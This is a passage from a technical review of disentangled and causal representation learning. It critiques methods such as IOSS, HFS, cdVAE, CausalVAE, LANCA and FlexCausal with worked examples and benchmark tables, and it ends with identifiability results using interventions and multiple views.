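IOSS = max over u in the product of the ranges of (min over z in the joint support of ‖u − z‖)

The original pair scores 0. The sum and difference score 0.47, because no picture has both the lowest sum and the lowest difference. With real data, a program draws random points u and finds the encoded picture nearest to each, so scores can be compared only when they use the same sample size and number of latent variables.

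Wang and Jordan tested IOSS on four image collections, which they sampled so that the true factors had correlations above 0.8. They compared the factors themselves with versions mixed by cubic polynomials. IOSS correctly gave the factors the better score in 89% to 99.8% of comparisons, depending on the collection. Total correlation did so in 86% of comparisons on one collection but only 7% to 16% on the other three, because it penalises correct variables for being correlated. A VAE with IOSS as a penalty also had a higher interventional robustness score (IRS) than the usual VAE variants.

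### Mixtures that keep the full range

Wang and Jordan also state that independent support settles the representation. According to their theorem, two continuous representations with bounded ranges, the same information and independent support can differ only in the order and scaling of individual variables, including nonlinear scaling. This is too strong. Let colour and shape each range from 0 to 1, and replace shape with

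shape′ = shape + ½ × colour × shape × (1 − shape)

For every colour, shape′ still covers the whole range from 0 to 1, and colour and shape′ together determine the shape. All the theorem's conditions hold, yet changing an object's colour from 0 to 1 while its shape stays at 0.5 moves shape′ from 0.5 to 0.625. The proof assumes that any mixture changes the ends of the range, which is true of linear mixtures such as the sum and difference but not of all curved ones.

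Variables with only two values can also pass the test when mixed. In the fruit example, the misleading pair, red and match, occurs in all four combinations and scores 0, just like red and round.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, add a condition on the mixing function, under which small changes in different factors must move the picture in directions at right angles to each other in the space of pixel values. They prove that this condition identifies even dependent factors if all combinations of factor values are possible and the mixing function meets further smoothness conditions. The condition excludes shape′ because changing the colour while keeping shape′ fixed also changes the real shape.

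Their example of a ball on a field shows why the range still matters. We can describe the ball's position by x and y coordinates or by its distance and direction from the centre. Both descriptions satisfy the right-angle rule. But on a rectangular field, the largest distances occur only towards the corners, so only x and y have independent support. On a circular field, the same criterion would select distance and direction.

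### When a combination never occurs

Rabbits do not swim in the sea, so a collection of animal pictures may show rabbits only on land and other animals both on land and at sea. A representation with one variable for "rabbit" and one for "sea" then has an IOSS of 1, although it describes both factors correctly. Training can lower this penalty by encoding the three observed combinations in one latent variable, which mixes the animal with its background.

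Wang and Jordan treat this as a case where one feature affects the support of another, and classify the two features as entangled. That classification doesn't help someone who wants to recognise a rabbit in an edited seascape. The problem also arises in photographs of people. In one of their samples of celebrity pictures, moustaches appeared only on men.

A finite collection of pictures cannot contain every combination of many factors, even when every combination is possible. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) arrived at the support condition independently in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, and required it only for pairs of latent variables. For each pair of variables, their HFS penalty combines every value of one variable in a batch of pictures with every value of the other. It then finds the combination that is farthest from its nearest match among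 the real pictures, and adds up these distances over all pairs of variables. A reconstruction term stops the encoder from reducing the penalty to zero by giving every picture the same code.

Roth and colleagues trained models on data with artificial correlations and tested them on data without any. Correlated test data would have distorted their measure, DCI disentanglement. The table gives median scores out of 100 on Shapes3D, a collection of computer-generated objects in coloured rooms.

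| Correlations in the training data | β-VAE | β-VAE with HFS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 91.2 |
| One pair of factors | 71.6 | 80.9 |
| Two pairs | 55.6 | 67.6 |
| Three pairs | 37.1 | 47.9 |
| One factor with all the others | 38.0 | 63.5 |

The penalty helps in every row, but correlation can still harm training. In the rows with one to three pairs, the correlation was so strong that a picture with the two factors at opposite ends of their ranges was more than 10²¹ times rarer than one with matching values, so in practice such pictures were absent. The last row used a weaker correlation and had the largest gain, which fits the idea that these missing pictures limit how much the penalty can help, although the same pattern did not appear on dSprites. On MPI3D, which has real images of a robot arm, the score in the last setting rose only from 11.8 to 16.1.

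Another approach trains the model so that factors taken from different pictures combine into valid new pictures, and does not penalize correlation between factors. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports a DCI score of 84 on Shapes3D when no factors are correlated and 80 when three pairs are, averaged over three training runs.

### Labels in place of the confounder

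Liu and colleagues, who introduced the fruit example, use labels to represent the confounder. In their method, cdVAE (2023), a person with subject knowledge chooses a label set C, which may or may not match the true confounders C*. They define an adjusted intervention, do^c, that treats the labels as if they were the confounders:

P(Z_i|do^c(Z_rest=z), X) = Σ_c P(Z_i|X, Z_rest=z, C=c) P(C=c)

A representation meets their criterion if this equals P(Z_i|X) for every latent variable. The idea is to require independence within each label group and allow correlation between groups. Suppose that the type of fruit and its place of origin both affect colour, shape and size:

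- **No information.** Without labels there is only one group, and the criterion becomes ordinary independence, which correct variables fail.
- **Partial information.** If the labels give only the type, some correlation remains within each group. Liu and colleagues argue that the weaker demand still makes the true factors easier to find.
- **Full information.** If the labels give both type and origin, do^c agrees with the true intervention. Irrelevant extra labels do no harm, provided that they are not effects of the factors.

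Accounting for only some of the shared causes can also hurt. If fruit type creates a positive correlation between redness and roundness, and origin creates a negative one, the two may cancel in the full collection. Grouping by type alone would then expose the negative correlation.

To implement the criterion, cdVAE gives each picture a separate normal distribution for every label value. The latent space is a mixture of these Gaussians:

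P(z|x) = Σ_c π_c(x) N(μ^c(x), Σ^c(x))

The encoder computes the mean μ^c and a diagonal covariance matrix Σ^c, so the noise in one latent variable is independent of the noise in the others. Another part of the network computes the weight π_c, which should be high for the picture's actual label. The loss has three terms:

L = reconstruction error + label error + KL(P(z|x,c) ‖ P(z|c))

### Which part of the objective does the work?

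Liu and colleagues justify the design with a theorem that if every Σ^c is diagonal, fixing the other latent variables does not change the expected value of Z_i within a label group. But a standard VAE encoder already has a diagonal covariance. The theorem concerns the random noise added to the code of one picture, whereas separating factors depends on how the means change from picture to picture. An encoder whose means represent "red" and "match" satisfies the theorem, as does one whose means represent "red" and "round".

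The KL term does not supply the missing pressure. In cdVAE, the prior's mean is not zero, as in an ordinary VAE, but the same as the mean of the encoder's output, so the means cancel:

KL = ½ Σ_i (σ_i² − log σ_i² − 1)

This penalises only variances that differ from 1. The encoder can spread the means so far apart that the noise hardly matters, which brings the model close to an ordinary autoencoder. The loss then does not penalise dependence between the means, even within a label group.

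A prior with one fixed mean per group would constrain the representation somewhat, but not enough to identify the factors. If colour and shape are independent and normal with variance 1 in every group, so are their sum and difference, each divided by √2, and the prior would fit this mixed pair as well as the correct one.

The published algorithm also departs from the mixture formula when decoding. It takes a code from each Gaussian and decodes the weighted sum of those codes, whereas a mixture would choose one Gaussian. If the apple code is 2 and the banana code is −2, a picture that could equally be either fruit gets a code near 0, which may represent neither.

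The remaining likely sources of improvement are the label error, the separate codes for each label and the freedom of the means. Liu and colleagues compared cdVAE with a conditional VAE, which also receives labels, and with GMVAE, which has a mixture of Gaussians but no labels. Neither did well, so labels alone or a mixture alone is not enough. But no experiment removed the terms of the cdVAE loss one at a time.

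### How well cdVAE performed

On CANDLE, Liu and colleagues formed four groups from two object colours and two wall colours. The CAUSAL-REP baseline is based on Wang and Jordan's work.

| Method | Reconstruction error | UC | CG | IOSS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.014 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Conditional VAE | 0.020 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| GMVAE | 0.018 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
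| CAUSAL-REP | 0.012 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| cdVAE | 0.008 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.16 |

The lead is clear, but an unconfoundedness (UC) of 0.35 still means that, on average, 65% of the latent variables assigned to at least one factor in a pair are assigned to both. The low IOSS is harder to interpret because CANDLE excludes some combinations, such as large objects in the hall, so even the true factors would not score 0.

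The labels in this test record colours, which are factors, not common causes of the factors. If every object in a group is the same colour, colour and shape can't be correlated within that group, whatever the encoder does. The label error also trains the network to recognise those colours. The results are therefore stronger evidence for using labels than for adjusting for a confounder.

Liu and colleagues also used Shapes3D (also called 3dshape), after adding a correlation between object colour and shape to half of the training pictures. They used the maximal information coefficient, which detects both linear and nonlinear relationships, to measure recovery of the true factors. cdVAE scored 31.9, ahead of CAUSAL-REP at 26.8. cdVAE's IRS of 0.89 tied with FactorVAE's. The tie is uncertain because Liu and colleagues say their experiments used partial information about the confounder, but in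 a separate comparison the IRS was 0.87 with partial information and 0.89 with full information.

The researchers used the same data to test shape classification. They trained on pictures in which colour partly predicted shape, for example because red objects were cubes, and tested on pictures without that link. When half of the training pictures had the link, cdVAE classified 84.4% of the test pictures correctly, CAUSAL-REP 81.9% and β-VAE 80.7%. All three scored about 94% on pictures like the training set. Raising the share of training pictures with the link from 40% to 60% changed each test accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so the experiment gives little evidence of how the methods respond to stronger confounding.

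The amount of label information mattered more. With no labels, accuracy was 79.2%. Grouping by two of the four values of the shifting variable raised it to 84.5%, and using all four raised it to 88.2%. Adding cdVAE to a model trained with the IOSS penalty improved accuracy from 81.8% to 84.5%, about what cdVAE achieved without the penalty.

cdVAE requires discrete labels because it uses a separate Gaussian for each value. A researcher could divide a continuous confounder such as age into bands, but wide bands leave correlation within each group, and narrow bands contain few pictures. Łazęcka and Szczurek avoid bands by modelling each latent variable as a linear function of its own measured quantity plus separate noise. The latent variables are then independent once all the measured quantities are known. This method requires a measurement for every factor of interest and a nearly linear relationship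 between each measurement and its latent variable.

### Groups hidden inside a label

Even an accurate label may cover several kinds of data. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* gives the example of a motion sensor that records both an activity and the user's identity. "Walking" includes strolls and brisk walks, and one user rarely walks briskly. An earlier method, A-CMI, would make the activity and user codes independent among all walking records. Since pace and user are correlated there, at least one code has to lose information. Losing pace is a problem because a brisk walk looks much like running.

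The paper's own method, CoDID, looks for the hidden groups during training:

1. Cluster the activity codes within each label, letting the algorithm choose the number of clusters.
2. Within each cluster, shuffle the user codes among the records. Train a second network to distinguish real pairs of codes from shuffled ones, and train the encoder to make them indistinguishable.
3. Cluster the new codes and repeat.

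If a cluster mistakenly combines strolls and brisk walks, step 2 erases their difference, which makes the next clustering worse. CoDID therefore gives the shuffled pairs different weights. It learns the weights by taking a trial training step and checking that the encoder can still predict the activity and reconstruct the data.

The table shows accuracy in percent for four of the seven data sets. The digit task is to tell even from odd, and its test set reverses the training correlations. The dog pictures have a similar reversal. The last two columns show accuracy on new users or operating conditions.

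| Method | Coloured digits | Working or pet dogs | RealWorld activities | Machine faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training | 79.2 | 55.6 | 64.6 | 72.7 |
| A-CMI | 58.5 | 53.0 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| HFS | 66.5 | 46.8 | 48.9 | 75.4 |
| CoDID | 85.2 | 68.3 | 70.9 | 90.7 |

A-CMI was less accurate than ordinary training on four of the seven data sets, and HFS was less accurate on six, so imposing a relaxed independence condition can lower accuracy. CoDID was the most accurate on every data set, but the learned weights that safeguard it matter when it repeats the clustering. On the digits, a simpler version that clustered once scored 79.0%, and repeating the clustering without the weights lowered this to 76.5%.

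### Treating selection as a collider

Castorena (2023), in *Representation Disentanglement via Regularization by Causal Identification*, starts from a graph in which every factor has an arrow into the observation x, which makes x a collider. Castorena argues that networks exploit the dependencies that observing x creates among the factors, especially in data with selection bias, and proposes a regulariser called ReI. It changes the prior term of the VAE to

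KL(q(z|x, y_c) ‖ E_{p(y_rest)}[p(z|y)])

For each factor y_c, this pulls the code towards an average over the other factors, weighted by their overall frequencies, which do not depend on y_c.

On Shapes3D, ReI had a DCI score of about 96 both without correlations and when one factor was correlated with all the others, while β-VAE with HFS fell from 92 to 63. However, ReI received labels for all the factors and the competing methods received none, so most of the gap may come from the labels.

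Castorena also applied ReI to laser measurements of rocks, training on 585 reference samples on Earth. For potassium oxide, ReI's representation focused on wavelengths near 770 nanometres, where potassium is known to respond, while an ordinary VAE's representation spread across the spectrum. ReI predicted the potassium oxide content of Earth samples less accurately, with a typical error of 1.30 percentage points compared with 0.8. For aluminium and magnesium oxides, its predictions held up better on data from Mars.

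The collider graph has no node for selection, and ReI cannot make up for the discarded cases because it takes its frequencies from the data that remain after selection. Some dependences that appear after observing x are also valid. In the camel pictures, for example, evidence that a beige patch is sand should make a camel less likely.

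## Learning a causal graph among the latent variables

The disentangled causal process has no arrows between factors, so it cannot describe how a light affects a shadow. A representation of such a scene needs a causal graph among its latent variables, so that a program can change one variable and compute the effect on the others.

Many methods of this kind build on *CausalVAE*, in which Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020) placed an SCM between the encoder and decoder of a VAE. The earlier example, in which a pendulum's angle and a light's position determine a shadow's length and position, comes from Pendulum, one of their test sets.

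### From noise to a picture

A picture passes through CausalVAE in four steps:

1. The encoder turns the picture into a vector ε, with one noise term for each factor. Training pushes these terms towards independent standard normal distributions.
2. A causal layer turns the noise into latent variables z that can depend on one another. It uses a matrix A, whose entry A_ji is the strength of the arrow from z_j to z_i. The layer solves z = Aᵀz + ε, which gives z = (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹ε.
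3. A mask layer recomputes each latent variable from its parents: z_i = g_i(A_i ∘ z) + ε_i. A_i is the column of A with the arrows into z_i, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry, so variables with no arrow into z_i drop out. The function g_i is mildly nonlinear.
4. The decoder turns z into a picture.

Only the noise terms have to be independent, so the latent variables for the light and the shadow may be correlated.

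The graph must not contain loops. Checking possible graphs one at a time soon becomes impractical, since four variables allow 543 graphs without loops and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. Yang and colleagues instead use an acyclicity constraint, a formula that equals zero only if A has no loops:

H(A) = tr((I + kA∘A)ⁿ) − n = 0

Here n is the number of latent variables, k is a positive constant, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry of a matrix power is the total strength of all routes from a variable back to itself. Squaring the entries of A stops positive and negative strengths from cancelling. If two variables have arrows of strength a and b in opposite directions, H is 2k²a²b², which is zero only if one of the arrows is missing. Because H changes smoothly with A, ordinary gradient training can reduce it along with the other errors.

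### Moving the light

A simplified version with three variables shows how an intervention spreads. Let z_P be the pendulum's angle, z_L the position of the light and z_S the length of the shadow, each measured from its average:

z_P = ε_P

z_L = ε_L

z_S = 0.6 z_P + 0.8 z_L + ε_S

If the encoder finds noise terms of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 in a picture, the shadow variable is 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.2. During an intervention, the noise terms in the other equations stay the same.

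| | Pendulum | Light | Shadow length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| do(z_L = −0.5) | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| do(z_S = 0) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Moving the light shortens the shadow but does not move the pendulum. Setting the shadow directly changes neither the light nor the pendulum, so the decoder should then draw a physically impossible scene. Without the equations, changing only the light variable would leave the shadow at 1.2.

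As Yang and colleagues describe it, an intervention passes through the mask layer once, which is enough for Pendulum but not for longer chains. In Flow, another of their test sets, a ball raises the water in a cup, and the water's height affects how fast it flows out of a hole. A single pass after changing the ball would update the height but compute the flow from the old height. Later methods update the variables in causal order, so the change reaches every descendant.

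### What the labels contribute

Images alone cannot determine A. A decoder that receives z = (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹ε produces the same images as one that receives ε and does the multiplication itself, yet the second model has no arrows between its latent variables.

Yang and colleagues therefore use a label for every factor in every picture. The prior for each latent variable is a normal distribution centred on its label. The matrix A also has to predict each label from the labels of its parents. They fit A to the labels before training the rest of the network, so the graph comes largely from the labels rather than the pictures.

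Labels also explain most of the measured separation. On Pendulum, the maximal information coefficient (MIC) between latent variables and labels was 95.1 out of 100 for CausalVAE and 93.8 for a conditional VAE, which uses labels but has no causal layer. On Flow, the conditional VAE scored higher, at 75.5 to 72.1. A version of CausalVAE without labels or the mask layer scored 21.2 on Pendulum.

These figures have not replicated well. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed (2026), in *Causal Representation Learning on High-Dimensional Data*, ran the published code ten times on Pendulum and got an average MIC of 69.1, with a spread of 21.7. In a separate comparison, CausalVAE's latent variables matched the labels better than the conditional VAE's, but its images were much worse, with about 11 times the average error per pixel.

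Sadeghi and Abd Almageed also show that scores for methods without labels depend on how the evaluator pairs latent variables with factors. For one β-VAE trained on Flow, the MIC ranged from 13 to 67 across pairings.

### Supplying the graph in advance

In *SCM-VAE*, Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2022) object that CausalVAE's causal layer is linear, that its mask layer can find the true graph only with extra arrows added, and that the result depends on the starting values of A. They instead use a graph supplied by a person and train a separate nonlinear network for each equation.

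They also change the prior so that each latent variable's distribution depends on its parents' labels as well as its own. They are only partly right to criticise the old prior for making the factors independent. It does so once the labels are known, but latent variables centred on correlated labels are still correlated across pictures.

The simulator that draws the Pendulum pictures can also draw the correct result of an intervention. Komanduri and colleagues compared these correct results with the output of SCM-VAE and of a CausalVAE that had the true graph. After an intervention on the pendulum's angle, the average error was 0.022 for SCM-VAE and 0.064 for CausalVAE, and SCM-VAE was also better for the other three factors. On Flow, CausalVAE was slightly better for two of the four factors. This comparison is fairer than the MIC scores in the same paper, which measure SCM-VAE against labels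 combined with the graph and the other methods against the plain labels.

### Correcting the strengths of the arrows

CFI-VAE, a 2024 method, also uses a graph set in advance, but is designed to remove bias from the strengths of its arrows. In *Causal Representation Learning via Counterfactual Intervention*, Li, Sun and Feng give the example of age and baldness in celebrity photographs. A classifier predicts baldness from the age label, the picture and other information. They then set the age label to zero and take the change in the classifier's score as the effect of age. They expect the picture's influence to cancel because the picture is the same both times.

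They call the picture a confounder because it influences both labels, but that depends on what the labels represent. If they represent the person's real age and baldness, the picture is an effect of both, and the back-door criterion rules out adjusting for it. If they represent annotators' judgements, the picture does cause both, but there is little reason to think that one judgement causes the other. The training objective also rewards the classifier for predicting badly when the age label is missing, so it partly creates the effect that the subtraction measures.

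A second correction deals with dataset bias (bald people are rare in the photographs). It multiplies the loss for a class with k pictures by (1 − r)/(1 − rᵏ), with r = 0.5. If k counts a class's pictures across the whole training set, the correction does almost nothing, because the weights for 10 and 10,000 pictures differ by only 0.1%. If k counts only those in a training batch, a rare class gets up to twice the weight of a common one.

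Li and colleagues report an MIC of 99.7 on Pendulum, versus 93.7 for CausalVAE. On the photographs labelled for age, gender, baldness and beard, their method scored 62.6 and CausalVAE 60.9. Leaving out the dataset correction lowered their score on these photographs only to 61.9, but edited pictures then showed one of the graph's arrows instead of all four.

### Learning the graph without labels

LANCA, which Ong and colleagues introduced in December 2025, tries to replace labels with an assumption about the equations. In an additive noise model, each variable is a function of its parents plus independent noise:

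z_i = f_i(parents of z_i) + ε_i

When the variables are observed directly and the functions are nonlinear, this assumption usually determines the direction of the arrows. LANCA applies it to latent variables, in the opposite order from CausalVAE. It first computes z with the encoder, then subtracts from each variable the value predicted from its parents and trains the residuals to be independent. The encoder adds no random noise, because that noise would end up in the residuals. LANCA also learns an ordering of the variables and allows arrows only from earlier to later ones, which rules out loops without a penalty term.

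Ong and colleagues prove that if the learner already has the right graph and each latent variable follows one factor, the assumption lets any variable with parents differ from its factor only in scale and starting point. They also prove that the assumption cannot rule out latent variables that mix factors. In the three-variable example, the encoder could replace the shadow's length, 1.2, with the part that its causes do not explain, 0.2. All three latent variables would then be independent, and a graph with no arrows would fit perfectly. Moving the light would still move the shadow in the picture, because the decoder would add the causes' contribution back, so realistic edits do not prove that the graph is right.

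The table gives averages over ten training runs. Mutual information measures how much information the latent variables contain about their matching factors, and graph errors are the total number of missing, extra and reversed arrows.

| Method | Pendulum: mutual information | Pendulum: graph errors | Flow: mutual information | Flow: graph errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.92 | – | 0.02 | – |
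| FactorVAE | 1.21 | – | 0.43 | – |
| CausalVAE with labels | 2.01 | 7.4 | 2.22 | 5.8 |
| CausalVAE without labels | 1.01 | 5.3 | 0.38 | 4.9 |
| LANCA | 1.00 | 4.0 | 1.12 | 4.3 |

LANCA has the fewest graph errors, but its score of 4.0 on Pendulum is no better than that of a graph with no arrows, because the true graph has four. The original Flow graph has three arrows, so an empty graph would score 3.0, which is better than LANCA. Ong and colleagues conclude that LANCA tends to recover the causal structure in practice, but these scores do not support that. LANCA's mutual information on Flow is better evidence for the method. It is about three times that of CausalVAE without labels, though only half that of CausalVAE with labels.

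### Flexible noise and blocks of variables

*FlexCausal* (Jin, Tao and Zhai, 2026) returns to a fixed graph and full labels, and changes how the model represents each factor and its noise. Each factor gets a block of several latent variables. The encoder's random noise can be correlated within a block but not between blocks. Each block also has its own normalizing flow to model the noise in the causal equations. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that reshapes a normal distribution into a more complicated one, such as one with two peaks.

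Training also includes a consistency check. The program intervenes on one block, updates its descendants, decodes the result into a new picture and encodes that picture. In the new encoding, the changed block and its descendants should have their intended values, and all other blocks should be unchanged.

Jin and colleagues also intervene differently in FlexCausal, by moving a latent block along the line from the average code of pictures with low labels to that of pictures with high labels, for instance from "young" to "old". This avoids setting a latent variable to an arbitrary constant, which can produce a code that is unlike any in the training data and decodes into a poor picture. The result depends on the picture's starting point, so the intervention shifts pictures without setting them all to the same value.

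Jin and colleagues made a data set called Filter to test the flows. Its 12,000 pictures show a coloured, translucent triangle casting a shadow. The triangle's size and height determine the size of the shadow, and the colours of the triangle and the background determine its colour. The heights cluster around two values and the triangle's colours around three, so a single normal distribution describes either of them poorly. The table gives the MIC and then a related measure, the total information coefficient. The last two columns give results for sets of celebrity photographs.

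| Method | Filter | Pendulum | Smile | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCM-VAE | 89.4 / 63.2 | 81.5 / 76.4 | 52.6 / 43.7 | 38.1 / 29.7 |
| CausalVAE | 95.6 / 76.9 | 91.1 / 82.1 | 57.7 / 48.5 | 41.8 / 33.0 |
| FlexCausal | 98.9 / 89.5 | 98.9 / 90.1 | 60.3 / 54.9 | 41.6 / 37.2 |

FlexCausal takes the causal graph as an input, so it has no scores for graph recovery. On Filter, removing the flows lowered its MIC to 91.9, below that of CausalVAE, while removing the correlations within blocks lowered it only to 98.2. The flows therefore matter most, at least on Filter, which was designed to require them.

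FlexCausal's lead on Pendulum is hard to interpret because baseline scores vary between papers. SCM-VAE has an MIC of 81.5 in this table but 96.2 in its own paper. Reported averages for CausalVAE on Pendulum range from 69.1 to 95.1, a larger difference than the one between CausalVAE and FlexCausal in this table.

### How much people have to supply

| Method | Source of the graph | Labels |
|---|---|---|
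| CausalVAE | Training, mainly on the labels | Every factor in every picture |
| SCM-VAE | A person | Every factor in every picture |
| CFI-VAE | A person, with strengths learned from the labels | Every factor in every picture |
| LANCA | Training on the pictures | None in the training objective, but true factors guide the choice of settings |
| FlexCausal | A person | Every factor in every picture |

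Li and colleagues tested CFI-VAE with labels for only 10% of the pictures. Its average MIC over four data sets fell from 87.2 to 74.9, and they concluded that the task still needs full labelling. FlexCausal also relies heavily on labels. On the celebrity photographs, label errors have a weight of 3,000 in its objective, compared with 1 to 10 for the parts of the consistency check.

LANCA depends on labels more than its training objective suggests, because Ong and colleagues made two choices using information that someone with only unlabelled photographs wouldn't have. They tried many settings and kept those that scored best against the true factors. They also set the number of latent variables for Pendulum and Flow to the true number of factors.

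### A causal graph does not remove confounding

Jin and colleagues explicitly assume that no hidden confounder influences more than one of the factors. Komanduri and colleagues make the same assumption. CausalVAE and LANCA build it in by requiring independent noise terms. CFI-VAE does too, and its correction applies only to the strengths of the arrows.

Suppose the photographer who took the pendulum pictures put the light further to the right and pulled the pendulum further back in the afternoon. The time of day is then a hidden confounder, and it gives the light and the pendulum a correlation of, say, 0.64. A method that learns its graph can reproduce this correlation with a false arrow of strength 0.64 from the light to the pendulum. In the learned model, moving the light by one unit would then move the pendulum by 0.64, but the real pendulum would not move.

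FlexCausal cannot add that arrow because its graph is fixed. Neither the light nor the pendulum has parents, so each is its own noise term, and FlexCausal penalises dependence between noise terms. This penalty pushes the two blocks to mix, as requiring independent latent variables does when factors share a cause. The labels counteract this by pulling the blocks back towards the true factors.

This conflict probably already exists in the celebrity photographs. The usual graph for the Age set has arrows from age and gender to baldness and beard but none between age and gender, which implies that age and gender are independent. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed cite statistical tests in which the two were clearly dependent, and suggest a hidden confounder as the reason. The way the photographs were selected could also produce the dependence. Experiments on Pendulum and Flow cannot reveal the problem,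 because neither dataset contains a confounder outside the graph. cdVAE, by contrast, uses labels to represent the confounder but allows no arrows between factors.

Ong and colleagues claim that spare latent variables can handle confounding. They gave LANCA 12 latent variables for the six factors of CANDLE, a dataset of pictures of objects in photographed scenes, and argue that the extra ones absorb the scene's influence. This could work only if the encoder can infer the confounder's value from the picture. In the fruit example, half of the fruits that are red but not round are apples and half are bananas. If they look the same in the pictures, no latent variable can distinguish them. CANDLE is an easier case because the scene is visible and is itself one of the six factors.

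The experiment gives the claim little support. With five latent variables assigned to each factor, LANCA had an unconfoundedness (UC) of 0.52, compared with 0.43 for CausalVAE without labels and 0.27 for FactorVAE. But assigning five of the 12 latent variables to each factor at random would give a UC of about 0.72. With one latent variable per factor, LANCA's UC was 0.56, which means that 44% of the pairs of factors shared a latent variable, even though 12 are more than enough for each factor to have its own. LANCA had the highest interventional robustness score in the comparison, 0.80, but that score does not show where the influence of the scene went. All the models used boxes marking the object in each picture, and Ong and colleagues chose the settings by UC. They did not vary the number of latent variables or examine what the spare ones encoded, so their explanation for LANCA's lead remains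 untested.

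## When causal factors can be recovered, and a physical test

The causal autoencoders that separated the light, the pendulum and the shadow relied heavily on labels. Without labels or some other extra information, mixtures of the factors can fit the images just as well as the factors themselves. Locatello and colleagues proved this for independent factors.

### A rotation that leaves the data unchanged

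Let Z₁ and Z₂ be independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. They could be the position of the light and the angle of the pendulum, each measured from its average. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) ∝ exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

which depends only on the distance from the origin. A scatter plot of the two factors is a round cloud that looks the same however we turn it. Turning it by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

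W₁ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2

W₂ = (Z₂ − Z₁)/√2

W₁ and W₂ each mix the light with the pendulum. But they are jointly normal, with variance 1 and covariance (Var Z₂ − Var Z₁)/2 = 0, so they are independent. A decoder can undo the rotation before it draws the picture, so a model with W₁ and W₂ generates exactly the same images as a model with Z₁ and Z₂. *DSReg* (2026), a paper on learned models of an environment, notes that this limits every training objective that depends only on the distribution of the representation. Training would not reveal the rotation, so a later program that needed the light alone would receive a mixture.

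Other distributions have the same problem if the mixing function can be nonlinear. We can transform any independent continuous factors one by one into standard normal variables, rotate those, and transform the results back. The new variables have the original distributions and are still independent, but each depends on several of the original factors.

*A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) notes in its review of earlier theory that non-normal factors can be recovered if the mixing is known to be linear. For example, two independent uniform factors fill a square in a scatter plot. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which an extreme value of one variable rules out most values of the other, so the rotated variables are visibly dependent.

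### A second environment

Suppose a second set of pictures comes from the same mixing function, but Z₂ now has variance 4. The rotated variables have covariance (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Each has variance 2.5, so their correlation is 0.6. Requiring the latent variables to be independent in both environments therefore rules out the 45-degree rotation.

For a rotation by angle θ, the covariance in the second environment is 1.5 sin 2θ. This is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees, where the rotation just swaps the variables or flips their signs.

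The environments have to change the factors by different amounts. If both variances had risen to 4, the cloud would still be round. Xu and colleagues consider linear mixtures of normal factors that are independent within each environment. Their general condition is that, between some pair of environments, every factor's variance must change by a different ratio. Here the ratios are 1 and 4. With three factors and ratios of 1, 1 and 4, a rotation could still mix the two unchanged factors without changing the fit to the data.

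Even a successful theorem leaves some ambiguity. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) defines the usual goal as

Ẑ_j = ψ_j(Z_π(j))

where Ẑ_j is a learned variable, π reorders the factors and ψ_j is an invertible function. Each learned variable then corresponds to one factor, though perhaps on a stretched or bent scale. A weaker goal applies the same formula to blocks of variables. The blocks are separate from one another, but factors inside a block can remain mixed.

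### Interventions on single factors

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) groups methods for recovering causal factors by the extra information they use: interventions, several views of the same scene, or sequences in time.

The method chosen for interventions rests on a 2023 theorem by Buchholz and colleagues. The theorem assumes that the factors follow a linear SCM with independent normal noise. The mixing function may be nonlinear, but it must be deterministic and give different images for different settings of the factors. The data must include an environment without interventions and, for each factor, one that changes only that factor's equation. Under these conditions, the data determine both the factors and their causal graph, apart from the order and scale of the factors.

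The two-environment example shows how an intervention reveals a factor. The logarithms of the two densities differ by a constant plus 3z₂²/8, so the difference depends only on the factor that changed. The difference depends on both variables in the rotated coordinates, where the 3z₂²/8 term becomes 3(w₁ + w₂)²/16. A program can estimate the difference without knowing the factors by training a classifier to distinguish images from the two environments. It can then search for coordinates in which each intervention affects as few variables as possible.

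When a factor has parents in the graph, the difference usually depends on them too. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) lists what existing theorems require when neither the SCM nor the mixing function is linear. Each factor needs a matched pair of environments, and both interventions in the pair must cut the factor's link to its parents. The factor's two resulting distributions must differ almost everywhere. The samples must be independent, and the number of factors must be known. The factors can then be recovered up to order and reshaping.

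The requirements on interventions are much looser when the mixing is linear. Xu and colleagues describe a setting where each intervention may change several unknown factors at once, as long as the patterns of targets are linearly independent. With three factors, it is enough to have one environment that changes factors 1 and 2, one that changes 2 and 3, and one that changes 1 and 3.

*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) requires neither single-factor interventions nor linear mixing. It assumes the factors follow an additive noise model and recovers their graph exactly. But the variable recovered for a factor may still be mixed with any parent of that factor that also directly causes everything the factor causes. In the pendulum scene, the shadow causes nothing, so both its parents, the light and the pendulum, meet this condition. The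 variable recovered for the shadow could therefore be the shadow's length plus half the light's position.

### Several views of the same scene

Suppose each photograph of the pendulum comes with a reading from a light meter that responds only to the light. A program trains one encoder for the photographs and another for the readings, so that their outputs match each other and vary as much as possible from scene to scene. The photograph encoder cannot include information about the pendulum in its output, because the encoder for the readings could not match it.

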